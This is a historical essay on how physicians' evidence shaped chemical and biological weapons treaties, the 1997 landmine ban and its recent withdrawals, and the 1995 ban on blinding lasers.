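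Britain had proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and the American decision persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to do so. The Soviet Union, which had wanted a single ban on both, agreed in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975.

### Proving that Iraq had used gas

Banning chemical weapons took another two decades, because armies still wanted them and both superpowers had large stocks. In the early 1980s Iran complained that Iraq was gassing its soldiers, and Iraq denied it. Without proof, governments that did not want to offend Iraq could treat the question as open.

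In March 1984 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, sent four specialists from Australia, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland to Iran. The Spanish specialist, Manuel Dominguez, was an army doctor. The team examined patients in Iranian hospitals and collected samples from the battlefield, including liquid from an unexploded bomb, for analysis by laboratories in Europe. Each kind of evidence made up for weaknesses in the other. Iran could in principle have planted a bomb, but could hardly have faked wards full of men with the injuries that chemical weapons cause. Mustard gas causes no pain at first, but hours later it inflames the eyes, burns the airways and blisters the skin, especially moist skin. Nerve agents shrink the pupils and stop a person's breathing within minutes.

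The specialists reported that someone had used both mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun, but their task did not include identifying who. Dominguez examined Iranian casualties in European hospitals in 1985, and in 1986, after a second visit to Iran, the specialists stated that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons. The Security Council condemned the attacks but imposed no penalty despite the evidence, because several powerful governments did not want Iraq to lose the war. Iraq continued to use gas, and in March 1988 it killed several thousand people in an attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja.

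The examinations had two lasting effects. After the 1984 report, several Western governments found that Iraq had bought the ingredients for its chemical weapons through ordinary trade, and in 1985 they formed the Australia Group to coordinate export controls. The General Assembly and the Security Council also endorsed the Secretary-General's power to investigate alleged use, which had begun as an improvisation. Zanders traces the legal basis for this power to the 1925 protocol, so the missions gave that treaty some of the investigative procedures its drafters had left out.

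On 25 August 1988, days after the ceasefire with Iran, Iraqi aircraft attacked Kurdish villages in northern Iraq, and tens of thousands of people fled to Turkey. Iraq denied using gas, and neither Iraq nor Turkey would admit UN investigators. In October, Physicians for Human Rights (PHR), which later studied landmine injuries, sent three doctors to the refugee camps: Robert Cook-Deegan, Howard Hu and Asfandiar Shukri.

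The doctors had no bombs to sample, and six weeks had passed since the attack, so they investigated it as epidemiologists investigate an outbreak. They asked refugees a standard set of questions about what they had seen, smelled and felt, and in what order. This let them compare the accounts of people from different places, who would be unlikely to invent the same medical details. They also filmed interviews with eyewitnesses and examined people who still had injuries. Witnesses described aircraft dropping bombs that released coloured clouds, then the deaths of animals and people. Survivors' blisters and scars were consistent with mustard gas. But some people had died within minutes, too quickly for mustard gas, so the doctors inferred that Iraq had used at least one other agent, possibly a nerve gas. They published the work in the AMA's journal in 1989.

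Critics could object that the refugees had every reason to hate the Iraqi government and had talked to each other and to reporters for weeks, and that the doctors had only inferred the use of a second agent. In 1992 PHR and Middle East Watch went to northern Iraq and took soil from bomb craters in Birjinni, one of the villages attacked that day. Britain's chemical defence laboratory at Porton Down found traces of mustard gas in the samples, along with breakdown products of sarin, a nerve agent. These results confirmed both the refugees' accounts and the doctors' inference. PHR announced them in April 1993, three months after the Chemical Weapons Convention had opened for signature, too late to influence the text.

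### Iraq, the superpowers and the chemical industry

Doctors proved the use that gave the negotiations their urgency, but three other causes have better claims to the treaty.

Iraq's use of gas was itself a reason for states to want a stronger ban. Iranian soldiers, Kurdish refugees and photographs from Halabja provided evidence of the attacks even without a doctor's confirmation, and in 1990 Western governments had to send troops to the Gulf to face an army that had used gas. In January 1989, before Physicians for Human Rights had published its full report, 149 states met in Paris and reaffirmed the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons.

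A second explanation is the end of the Cold War. The United States had proposed intrusive inspections in 1984, apparently expecting the Soviet Union to refuse, but the Soviet government accepted the principle in 1987. In 1990 the two countries agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. They owned nearly all the chemical weapons in the world, so a ban was impossible while either objected.

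The chemical industry also supplied expertise. It had fought the 1925 protocol in the United States, but by the 1980s its reputation was poor and it wanted the public to see it as an opponent of chemical weapons. Meselson told Statecraft that Monsanto and DuPont each released an employee to help the negotiators with verification. Diplomats did not know what samples inspectors should take, what records they should ask for or how much of a factory they needed to see. The companies also had an interest in keeping the rules tolerable.

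The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans possession as well as use, and its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), inspects military stocks and civilian factories. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the members' declared stockpiles, which had totalled more than 72,000 tonnes. The treaty would probably have existed without the doctors, because both superpowers had come to want it, but governments that preferred to believe Iraq's denials would have been harder to persuade.

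Medical reports have since had faster effects. On 24 August 2013, three days after a gas attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, Médecins Sans Frontières announced that hospitals it supported had received about 3,600 patients with signs of nerve poisoning in under three hours, and that 355 of them had died. A UN team that included WHO staff then found sarin in survivors' blood. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, but it was under threat of American air strikes, which Iraq had not faced in 1988.

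### Drugs as weapons and the law enforcement exemption

The convention allows toxic chemicals for some purposes, including "law enforcement including domestic riot control", because governments wanted their police to keep tear gas. But it forbids the use of riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare. The United States had insisted for years that the 1925 protocol did not cover the tear gas it used in Vietnam, and this ban settled much of that dispute.

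The WHO's consultants had already raised doubts about tear gas. According to Medical Tribune, they found no sharp line between harassing and lethal agents, since a gas that irritates a healthy adult outdoors can kill a small child or an old person in a closed room. PHR had reached similar conclusions after examining the use of tear gas in South Korea in 1987. The negotiators defined riot control agents as chemicals whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. But the treaty permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", and the word "including" left open whether police could use something stronger. On a narrow reading, riot control agents are the only toxic chemicals that police may use against people, apart from lawful executions, while a broad reading allows any chemical outside the treaty's most restricted lists, in types and quantities that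 suit the purpose.

Russia's government acted on a broad reading. On 23 October 2002 about 40 armed Chechens seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside. On the third night security forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol through the ventilation, stormed the building and killed all the hostage-takers. About 130 hostages, roughly one in seven, also died, nearly all from the drug rather than gunfire. The health minister said the substance derived from fentanyl, a powerful opioid, and could not in itself be called lethal. Ten years later chemists at Porton Down identified two fentanyl-type drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil, from the clothing and urine of British survivors.

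An anaesthetist would have expected deaths. Opioids cause unconsciousness and suppress breathing, and a dose that makes everybody unconscious will suppress breathing in some. In an operating theatre, a specialist adjusts the dose for one patient of known weight and health and keeps the airway open. In an auditorium, people near a vent inhale more than people at the back, and the audience can range from children to pensioners. The Russian authorities made matters worse by not telling ambulance crews what they had used. Many victims choked while lying on their backs. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that the decision to use gas had not itself violated the right to life, because the militants had explosives and might have killed everyone, but that the poor planning of the rescue had.

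Defenders of incapacitating drugs as weapons argue that they may save lives when every other option is worse. In *The Use of Drugs as Weapons* (2007), the British Medical Association (BMA) responded that no existing drug could incapacitate people in a tactical situation without killing a significant number of them, and that none was likely to in the foreseeable future. It advised doctors not to help develop such weapons or train people to use them, and warned that using drugs this way would weaken the convention. In 2005, Forster had called the use of pharmaceutical agents as weapons a reality with "tragic results". The ICRC later held expert meetings, and in 2013 it urged governments to limit chemicals for law enforcement to riot control agents.

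On 1 December 2021 the member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the law enforcement exemption. Australia, Switzerland and the United States led the campaign for the decision, and Russia and China voted against it.

The BMA and the ICRC supplied the arguments for the decision, which rests on the doctors' point that nobody can control the dose in an aerosol. Governments acted fourteen years after the doctors did. By then Russia had poisoned a former spy in Salisbury and an opposition leader, Alexei Navalny, with nerve agents, which made many governments keener to confront it and helped to win votes for the decision. The United States, whose military had once studied calming drugs as weapons, had also changed its mind. The decision does not cover darts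 or injections. It is an agreed interpretation, not an amendment, and the states that voted against it can claim not to share that interpretation.

### Doctors who made the weapons

Doctors' authority in these debates rested on the assumption that they act in their patients' interests, but doctors ran some of the worst weapons programmes.

Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army physician, ran Unit 731 in occupied Manchuria for most of the period from 1932 to 1945. According to Christopher and colleagues, it had 150 buildings and more than 3,000 scientists and technicians. Staff infected prisoners with anthrax, plague, cholera, dysentery and meningitis, and at least 10,000 prisoners died of the infections or were executed afterwards. The unit also attacked at least eleven Chinese cities, contaminating food and water and releasing up to 15 million fleas at a time to start plague outbreaks. An attack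 on Changteh in 1941 reportedly made about 10,000 of Japan's own soldiers ill and killed 1,700. While the United States was trying Nazi doctors at Nuremberg, American officials gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity from prosecution in return for their data, which they took for the American weapons programme.

South Africa's Project Coast began in 1981, six years after the country joined the biological weapons treaty. It was led by Wouter Basson, a cardiologist who was also President P. W. Botha's doctor. The programme's laboratories produced large quantities of tear gas and illegal drugs, worked on a vaccine to reduce fertility, and supplied items for assassins, including chocolates laced with botulinum toxin and cigarettes containing anthrax. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission exposed much of this in 1998. A judge acquitted Basson of criminal charges in 2002. The medical profession's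 council found him guilty of unprofessional conduct in 2013, but a court set the proceedings aside in 2019 over possible bias on the panel.

Ishii and Basson were doctors, and their training qualified them for weapons work, since someone who knows how to prevent infection also knows how to cause it. In 1990, 45 years after Unit 731, the World Medical Association declared it unethical for doctors to take part in research on chemical or biological weapons. Professional discipline did not stop Basson, who worked in secret for a government that wanted what he made. A physicians' organisation can publicly oppose a weapon, but it has little power over members whom a state protects.

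### A biological treaty without inspectors

In 1972 governments accepted a biological weapons treaty without inspections because they thought the weapons were of little military use and the Soviet Union would not have accepted foreign inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Russia is the only state to have used this procedure. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of breaking the treaty at Ukrainian laboratories, and the Council rejected its request for an investigation.

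The Soviet Union had begun a vast secret weapons programme soon after signing the treaty. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes that the security police did not find, and the samples showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 Meselson, who had earlier thought the official story plausible, took a team to the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the day of the leak. Doctors had proved a violation, but it took thirteen years and was possible only because the Soviet Union had collapsed.

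Verification is also harder for biological weapons than for chemical ones. A chemical arsenal requires thousands of tonnes of agent and large factories, whereas fifty kilograms of spores would fit in a car, and a vaccine plant uses much the same equipment as a weapons plant. From 1995 a group of member states nevertheless drafted a protocol with declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

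The drug industry's trade association had lobbied against inspections, but Meselson believes it had never consulted its members. After the talks had collapsed, Roy Vagelos, who ran Merck, told him over lunch that the company would have welcomed inspections, because a drug maker's secrets are in its research laboratories, not its factories. Vagelos's opinion may not have been typical. Even so, the drug companies' lobbyists gave a reluctant government another reason to abandon the talks, whereas chemical companies had lent experts to the negotiators.

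Some experts also doubt that a weak protocol would be better than none. Meselson supports verification if it would create more security than insecurity, but fears that easily evaded rules would encourage cheating. He thinks even an unverified treaty has some force, because a government planning a secret programme has to consider what would happen if others found out.

The Biological Weapons Convention's 2022 review conference set up a working group to reconsider compliance and verification and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. It missed that date. Many developing countries want a binding agreement that also gives them access to biotechnology, and the group works by consensus. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system, without explaining what it would inspect.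 In 2026 the convention still has no inspectors. The group's mandate runs until the next review conference, due by 2027.

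## War surgeons and the landmine ban

Doctors who investigated gas attacks had to show that someone had used a weapon the law already forbade. Armies, by contrast, laid landmines openly, and the law permitted this within limits, so doctors had to persuade governments to give up an ordinary weapon that most of them stockpiled.

An anti-personnel mine is an explosive charge that goes off when a person steps on it, picks it up or catches a tripwire. Armies first used these mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing anti-tank mines. By the 1980s, armies and irregular forces were scattering them in large numbers over farmland, paths and villages.

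### Wounds in two Red Cross hospitals

In 1991 the ICRC was sending surgical teams to 13 hospitals in Asia and Africa. The surgeon Robin Coupland and the medical coordinator Adriaan Korver had noticed that mine victims arrived with a few recognisable kinds of injury, which medical journals had barely described. They took a calendar year's records from two of the hospitals, which they could not name because of the ICRC's neutrality, and sorted 757 patients by how the mine had injured them.

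*Injuries from antipersonnel mines* (Coupland and Korver, 1991) reported that 201 of the patients had stood on a buried mine, 369 had fragment wounds from a mine that went off near them, and 41 had been handling one. The other records were too vague to classify. People who had stood on a mine fared worst. The explosion usually tore off a foot or part of the leg and blew earth and the remains of the foot upwards. The mines tore off 186 of these patients' feet and legs, and surgeons had to amputate another 24. The patients needed an average of 4.6 operations, compared with 2.5 for people with fragment wounds, and about three quarters needed blood, compared with 14 per cent.

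Coupland and Korver recorded 210 leg amputations among 201 people, so most must have lost only one leg, although they wrote that such a patient usually loses both. *Victims of Antipersonnel Mines* (Coupland and Russbach, 1994) covers a larger ICRC series of 3,264 mine injuries, in which 1,284 people needed one leg amputated and 110 needed both.

Only six of the 757 patients died in hospital, largely because most patients had taken more than six hours to arrive, and people with the worst injuries had died before reaching it. The ICRC's surgeons thought they saw fewer than one in ten of Afghanistan's mine victims.

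The harm continued after the patient went home. Coupland and Korver warned that amputees in poor countries might face divorce, unemployment or crime. They also needed artificial legs for the rest of their lives. *Toward a global ban on landmines* (1995), an article in the Red Cross's journal, includes a calculation by Alain Garachon, who ran the ICRC's rehabilitation programme. A child who loses a leg at ten and lives another 40 or 50 years will need about 25 artificial legs. At $125 each, they cost $3,125, or at least 17 years' income in countries where people earned $10 to $15 a month.

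Coupland and Korver wrote their paper for other surgeons and did not ask for a ban, but campaigners used it. Smith, Devine and colleagues (2017), in *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices*, call the paper an important basis of the campaign that led to the 1997 treaty. Their team included surgeons and a trauma nurse from a military hospital in Afghanistan.

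### Logbooks in Cambodia

Another group of investigators had counted mine injuries in Cambodia a few months earlier. In March 1991 Eric Stover, a consultant for Human Rights Watch, recruited James Cobey, an orthopaedic surgeon trained in epidemiology. The third member was Rae McGrath, a former army engineer who had founded the Mines Advisory Group, a British mine-clearing charity.

In Physicians for Human Rights' *Our Work Isn't Finished Yet*, Cobey recalls wanting numbers, while Stover wanted testimony. Cobey visited government, charity and ICRC hospitals in Cambodia, talked to nurses, and counted the operations on mine victims in about two years of surgical logbooks. The team scaled up that count using estimates of the country's population and number of hospitals, and concluded that mines had injured one Cambodian in every 236.

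Cobey describes the one in 236 Cambodians as people who stepped on a mine and reached a hospital. But Cambodia had about 8.5 million inhabitants, so the ratio gives about 36,000 people, close to the 35,000 amputees that Physicians for Human Rights' *Where We Work* attributes to the same report. The ratio therefore probably describes people who had lost a limb, which would leave out the dead and the survivors who kept their limbs. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported from the study that at least 6,000 Cambodians lost limbs to mines in 1990 and that almost as many bled to death.

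A count based on logbooks and a guess at the population can only be approximate, but it was far better than anything governments had, and people kept quoting it long after it was out of date. The Phnom Penh Post's *Mines on the map, and money in the bank* noted that nobody had revised the one-in-236 figure for more than four years. By then, mine clearers had checked 898 of Cambodia's 1,900 mapped minefields and found no mines in 376 of them.

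The campaign's most famous figure, that 100 million or more mines lay in the ground, had even weaker support. It came from mine-clearance experts and the American State Department, and campaigners, UN officials and the Norwegian Nobel Committee all repeated it. Days before governments signed the treaty, Chris Giannou, the medical coordinator of the ICRC's own campaign for a ban, listed it among the "fictions" about landmines because nobody knew how many there were (Giannou (1997), in *Antipersonnel landmines*). The doctors' figures were less dramatic, but they were based on patients who had been treated.

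### Six organisations demand a total ban

*Landmines in Cambodia: The Coward's War* came out in September 1991. According to Human Rights Watch's summary, *The Coward's War* (1991), the report reviewed existing law and found that the mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had failed to protect civilians. Physicians for Human Rights (PHR) describes the report as the first call for a comprehensive ban.

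In 1992 six organisations formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL): Physicians for Human Rights (PHR), Human Rights Watch, the Mines Advisory Group, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, Handicap International and Medico International. Half of them had a medical character, since PHR represented physicians, Medico was a medical aid charity, and a doctor directed Handicap International. But the veterans' foundation did much of the coordinating, and its landmines director, Jody Williams, ran the campaign. In 1993 Aryeh Neier, formerly of Human Rights Watch, advised the members to "stigmatize" mines as the world had stigmatised chemical and biological weapons.

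Cobey toured medical societies, and PHR persuaded the American Medical Association (AMA) and dozens of other health bodies to call landmines a danger to public health and endorse a ban. The ICRC's medical division meanwhile brought 60 military officers, diplomats, lawyers, doctors and mine clearers to Montreux in April 1993. It also invited manufacturers, but none replied. Some participants wanted an immediate total ban, while others preferred to start by banning mines that detectors could not find or that did not self-destruct.

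Governments began to act about a year after the Cambodia report, but only on exports. The United States suspended its exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, and in December 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a halt to trade in mines that harm civilians. A ban on use still looked unlikely. In July 1995 Cyrus Vance, a former Secretary of State who headed the American delegation at a UN meeting on mine clearance, told reporters that "an outright ban is impossible" because most countries did not want one.

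### Why the surgeons could not prove unnecessary suffering

The CCW's members met in Vienna in October 1995 to review the treaty. The rule against unnecessary suffering seemed to offer a way to ban mines. If mines injured soldiers more than their military purpose required, they were already illegal, and the members only had to confirm it.

Since 1991, ICRC hospitals had filled in a form for every war-wounded patient. Coupland (1996) used these forms in *The Effect of Weapons* to compare patients who reached hospital within 24 hours of being hurt.

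| Cause of wound | Died in hospital | Average stay of survivors (days) | Operations per survivor | Survivors given blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets | 4.9% | 18.1 | 2.1 | 16.4% |
| Shell, bomb and grenade fragments | 4.2% | 13.7 | 1.9 | 14.2% |
| All mines | 3.9% | 21.5 | 2.8 | 33.3% |
| Mines, where the patient lost a leg | 6.4% | 32.3 | 4.0 | 74.9% |

People who lost a leg to a mine stayed in hospital almost twice as long as people with bullet wounds, had almost twice as many operations and were more than four times as likely to need blood. All the amputees were left permanently disabled. Yet Coupland admitted that supporters of a ban had been unable to prove in Vienna that mines cause unnecessary suffering.

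The rule requires weighing injury against military purpose, but the surgeons could measure only the injury. When the ICRC asked military experts about the purpose at a meeting in January 1994, they acknowledged the humanitarian disaster but generally agreed that mines were necessary, since any substitute would take more resources and put more of their own men at risk. If they were right, the suffering, however terrible, served a military purpose.

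A defender of mines could also cite the table, because fewer patients died among those with mine injuries of all kinds than among those with bullet wounds. Harry Gilchrist had defended gas in the 1920s on the same grounds. The 1868 St Petersburg Declaration had also accepted disabling enemy soldiers as a legitimate aim, and a mine that takes off a foot disables a soldier. To answer this argument, the surgeons had to show that losing a leg was worse than a fair chance of being killed by a rifle, which hospital records cannot establish.

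Governments had also never agreed how much suffering was too much. Coupland thought the argument would stay "visceral or philosophical" until someone set limits, and in 1996 he proposed medical ones, which governments did not adopt. The Vienna session did adopt a ban on blinding lasers, but even then governments did not agree that blinding a soldier caused unnecessary suffering.

The delegates in Vienna instead spent their time discussing mines that would destroy themselves after a set period and mines with enough metal for detectors to find. Alliant Techsystems, an American mine manufacturer, had lobbied the office of Senator Patrick Leahy, the ban's main supporter in Congress, to keep self-destructing mines legal. The conference ended without agreement, and the Geneva session that closed in May 1996 produced new restrictions but no ban.

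### Mines as a public health problem

Campaigners also argued that mines injure farmers as well as soldiers and remain dangerous after the war is over. This argument did not depend on how a soldier's wound compared with other wounds.

The ICRC's hospital figures gave less support than campaigners implied to the claim that mines were unusually indiscriminate while a war was going on. Women, boys under 16 and men over 50 made up 32 per cent of the mine injuries that Coupland and Russbach analysed, but by Coupland's 1996 count they made up 35 per cent of all the war-wounded in ICRC hospitals. On these figures, civilians were no larger a share of those injured by mines than of those injured by bullets and shells. The measure is crude, because it counts every man between 16 and 49 as a fighter, including the farmers and woodcutters who most often walk on mined land, and it misses women who never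 got to a hospital.

When the government in Kabul fell in April 1992, refugees started home across Afghanistan, and mine injuries at the ICRC's hospitals on the Pakistani border rose sharply. Mines, unlike bullets, keep injuring people after the shooting stops, so an epidemiologist would treat a minefield as a lasting source of exposure, like a polluted well.

In the mid-1990s, researchers began studying households rather than hospitals. *Social cost of land mines in four countries*, a survey in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique, found that one household in 20 had had a mine victim and that a third of the victims had died in the blast. Families with a victim were 40 per cent more likely to have trouble finding enough food. The survey estimated that without mines, farm output could rise by at least 88 per cent in Afghanistan and by 135 per cent in Cambodia. Such estimates assume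 that only mines kept farmers off the land, which was seldom true in a country that had just been at war.

The public health argument was harder for supporters of mines to answer. A general could tell a surgeon that an injury had served a military purpose, but he could not say this about a child hurt ten years after the armistice, when the mine no longer protected anyone. The best remaining answer was self-destructing mines, but campaigners objected that the irregular forces laying mines in most civil wars would keep using the cheap, permanent kind. A complete ban would at least cut off the supply. Robert Lawrence, who chaired PHR's board, later called the treaty "a vaccination against the scourge of landmines". Boston doctors had made the same argument for prevention about nuclear war in 1962, but governments could ban mines without their rivals' consent.

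### Canada, the veterans, the generals and Diana

Canada provided a forum for that measure in October 1996, when Lloyd Axworthy invited governments to return and sign a ban within fourteen months. According to the Canadian parliamentary library, as summarised in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), this worked because Canada treated campaigners as partners, assembled small and middle powers that already agreed with each other, and deliberately bypassed the UN's consensus bodies. Doctors had no part in the decision to bypass those bodies, which was probably the decisive step, because the states that already wanted a ban had got nothing from the CCW. Belgium had banned mines on its own in 1995, and without Canada's initiative other governments would probably have done the same one by one, with no common treaty for years.

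Soldiers made the military case for a ban, which surgeons could not. In 1996 the ICRC published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study of mine warfare since 1940 by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had directed the UN's mine clearance programme. He concluded that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome of a battle and that their limited value did not justify the harm they did to civilians. Serving and retired officers from several countries endorsed this. That April the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation organised an open letter in the New York Times, in which fifteen retired American commanders told President Clinton that a ban would be humane and militarily responsible. The signatories included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War. Veterans who had lost limbs to mines were also harder to dismiss as naive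 than doctors were.

Military opinion was divided. The officers who advised the ICRC in 1994 had found mines necessary, and most of the Pentagon continued to oppose a ban. A defence minister who wanted to sign could do so without unanimous military support, as long as enough respected generals said the army could manage without mines.

Diana, Princess of Wales, drew wide attention to landmines when she walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in January 1997. She died on 31 August, the day before the Oslo conference opened, and Maslen and Herby partly credit the press attention that followed for the conference's success. Most of the states at the Brussels meeting had already endorsed a total ban in June, so that attention cannot have created the majority, but it may have made it harder for wavering governments to insist on exceptions.

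The UN also had practical reasons to be concerned about landmines. Jody Williams remarked in 1993 that the issue gained visibility when exploding mines interfered with peacekeeping operations.

In October 1997 the Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize to the ICBL and Williams, crediting them with turning a ban "from a vision to a feasible reality". PHR shared the prize as a founding member of the ICBL. The doctors' influence on this treaty is easier to trace than their influence on the nuclear agreements of 1963 and 1987. They counted the injured before any government acted, helped to found the main campaign, and belonged to the ICRC, which got its wording into the text. They did not win the legal argument they were best qualified to make, and the treaty came about because the campaign stopped depending on that argument.

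### What the treaty changed

Global Rift counts 122 signatories on 3 and 4 December 1997, while Maslen and Herby count 121. The treaty took effect on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty. Its members may never use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land.

The treaty's clearest effect has been on stockpiles. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual report, found that 94 member states had together destroyed more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine had missed their deadlines by 17 and 15 years, respectively. Clearance has been slower, though 32 members have now cleared all their known minefields, most recently Croatia in March 2026.

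Casualty figures are harder to interpret. The campaign's annual counts, which include victims of other unexploded munitions, fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 3,500 in 2013 and then rose again. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) gives the latest count, at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, 10 per cent more than the year before. Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 84 per cent were civilians and half of those civilians were children. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties and Syria 1,602, together just over half the world total, and neither country belongs to the treaty. Syria's figure jumped because people were going home after the Assad government fell, as Afghans had done in 1992.

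Many of these people were casualties of improvised mines, which armed groups make themselves, rather than the factory-made mines that campaigners had in mind in the 1990s. Improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other kind. The treaty covers them if the victim sets them off, but armed groups do not sign it. Improvised mines also do more damage than manufactured ones. Smith and colleagues studied 100 people who had lost limbs to improvised devices in Afghanistan, and 70 of them had lost more than one, compared with about 10 per cent in the ICRC's figures for ordinary mines. Casualties from manufactured mines also tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, the most since 2011.

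The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. While the Obama administration was reviewing its landmine policy, the presidents of the AMA and 18 other health associations, representing more than 700,000 professionals, wrote to ask the president to join, according to Physicians for Human Rights' *Nation's Leading Health Professionals Ask President to Join Landmine Ban*. In May 2010, 68 senators had written to him with the same request, one more than the Senate needs to approve a treaty. Obama did not join the treaty. The Pentagon was concerned about Korea, and the State Department had said in 2004 that mines still had a "valid and essential role" in protecting American forces, as The Christian Century reported. In Tbilisi, generals from around the Black Sea and Caucasus told Cobey that if the strongest army in the world would not sign, neither would they.

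The United States had nonetheless stopped using mines after 1991, according to PHR, and had stopped exporting them. It relaxed that restraint in late 2024, when it announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

### Five withdrawals and a suspension

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Under the treaty's rules, each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last on 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the reason.

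The treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals. Five have left and Lebanon has joined, which makes 162 in late 2026.

Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way, because a state still at war when its six-month notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. In mid-2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which some newspapers reported as a withdrawal. Its foreign ministry argues that Russia, which never joined, has used mines on a huge scale and gained an "asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The Monitor's ban policy editor, Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, disputes that the treaty allows suspension (UN News, 2025), as do Canada and the UN. The Monitor has found growing signs that Ukraine used anti-personnel mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently dropped by drones, though it could not tell how many.

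According to Human Rights Watch (2025), the ICRC, the UN Secretary-General, at least 22 member states, more than 100 Nobel laureates and 80,000 people who signed a petition objected to the five withdrawals. These objections did not change any government's mind. The departing governments did not dispute what mines do to people, and the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states promised to go on protecting civilians, but the governments now saw more military value in mines. Blagden's study and the generals' letter came from a decade when few Europeans expected a Russian invasion. In 2023 Russian minefields helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive, and analysts quoted in The Star's *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025) thought that mines could also slow Russia's advances.

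That evidence is less conclusive than it looks, because the Russian minefields combined anti-personnel mines with anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty. The five countries that left had all joined after the first wave of members, Finland and Poland in 2012, and the Finnish army had never been happy about joining. The withdrawals may therefore reflect support for the ban that had always been weak in those countries.

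The public health argument also has a weakness. It rests on the total harm done over decades, and a government that fears losing its country within weeks gives that harm little weight. In 1997 most signatories could accept the doctors' case with little military sacrifice. The five states on Russia's border now think the sacrifice is large, and better surgical data would not reduce it.

The doctors' evidence is still relevant to what these countries do next. A defender lays mines on its own soil, so its own farmers and returning refugees are most likely to step on them later. Ukraine's authorities estimated in February 2026 that about 132,000 square kilometres, more than a fifth of the country, might already contain mines or unexploded munitions.

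## A ban before use and a medical test that failed

The ICRC's surgeons treated thousands of mine victims before governments banned mines. When the ICRC began to worry about lasers that could blind soldiers, it had almost no patients with such injuries, so its experts had to predict them. Governments still banned blinding lasers in 1995, two years before they banned mines. In 1997 the ICRC proposed a medical test for all weapons, based on its hospital records, but governments rejected it.

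### Predicting an injury

Armies already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets. Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few states interested in such weapons objected, and most others thought they were science fiction. She was then deputy head of the ICRC's legal division and took part in the later negotiations.

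The ICRC found enough reports in military journals to take the subject seriously and held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Eye specialists and laser engineers worked out what a battlefield laser would do to the eye. Surgeons and psychiatrists who had treated war injuries compared sudden blindness with other disabilities. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries considered these findings. They disagreed about whether the law already forbade blinding, but most wanted a treaty.

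The ICRC summarised the medical case in *Blinding laser weapons*. The eye concentrates light on the retina by a factor of 100,000 or more, so a beam too weak to harm skin can destroy the central retina, which no operation can repair. Surgeons can sometimes treat damage at the retina's edge, but only within about 48 hours and with equipment that is rare near battlefields. Goggles would not help, because they block only the wavelengths their makers expect, and a portable laser could switch between several.

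The ICRC added that blindness usually brings severe depression and leaves a person almost unable to work or live independently. Many blind people can do more than this after training, but soldiers in poor countries might never get that training. The World Blind Union supported the ban.

### Whether it is better to blind than to kill

W. Hays Parks, a lawyer for the US Army, had set out the case for the weapon in a 1988 legal opinion, which the ICRC reprinted as *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). He argued that because the law lets soldiers kill their enemies, it cannot require that every wound heal by the end of the war. Bullets, shells and mines also blind people, and often kill them, so he considered laser injuries "more humane". He also saw an apparent contradiction in a ban, under which a soldier could lawfully blind men riding on a tank while measuring its distance with a laser,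 but could not aim the same beam at a man walking ten metres away.

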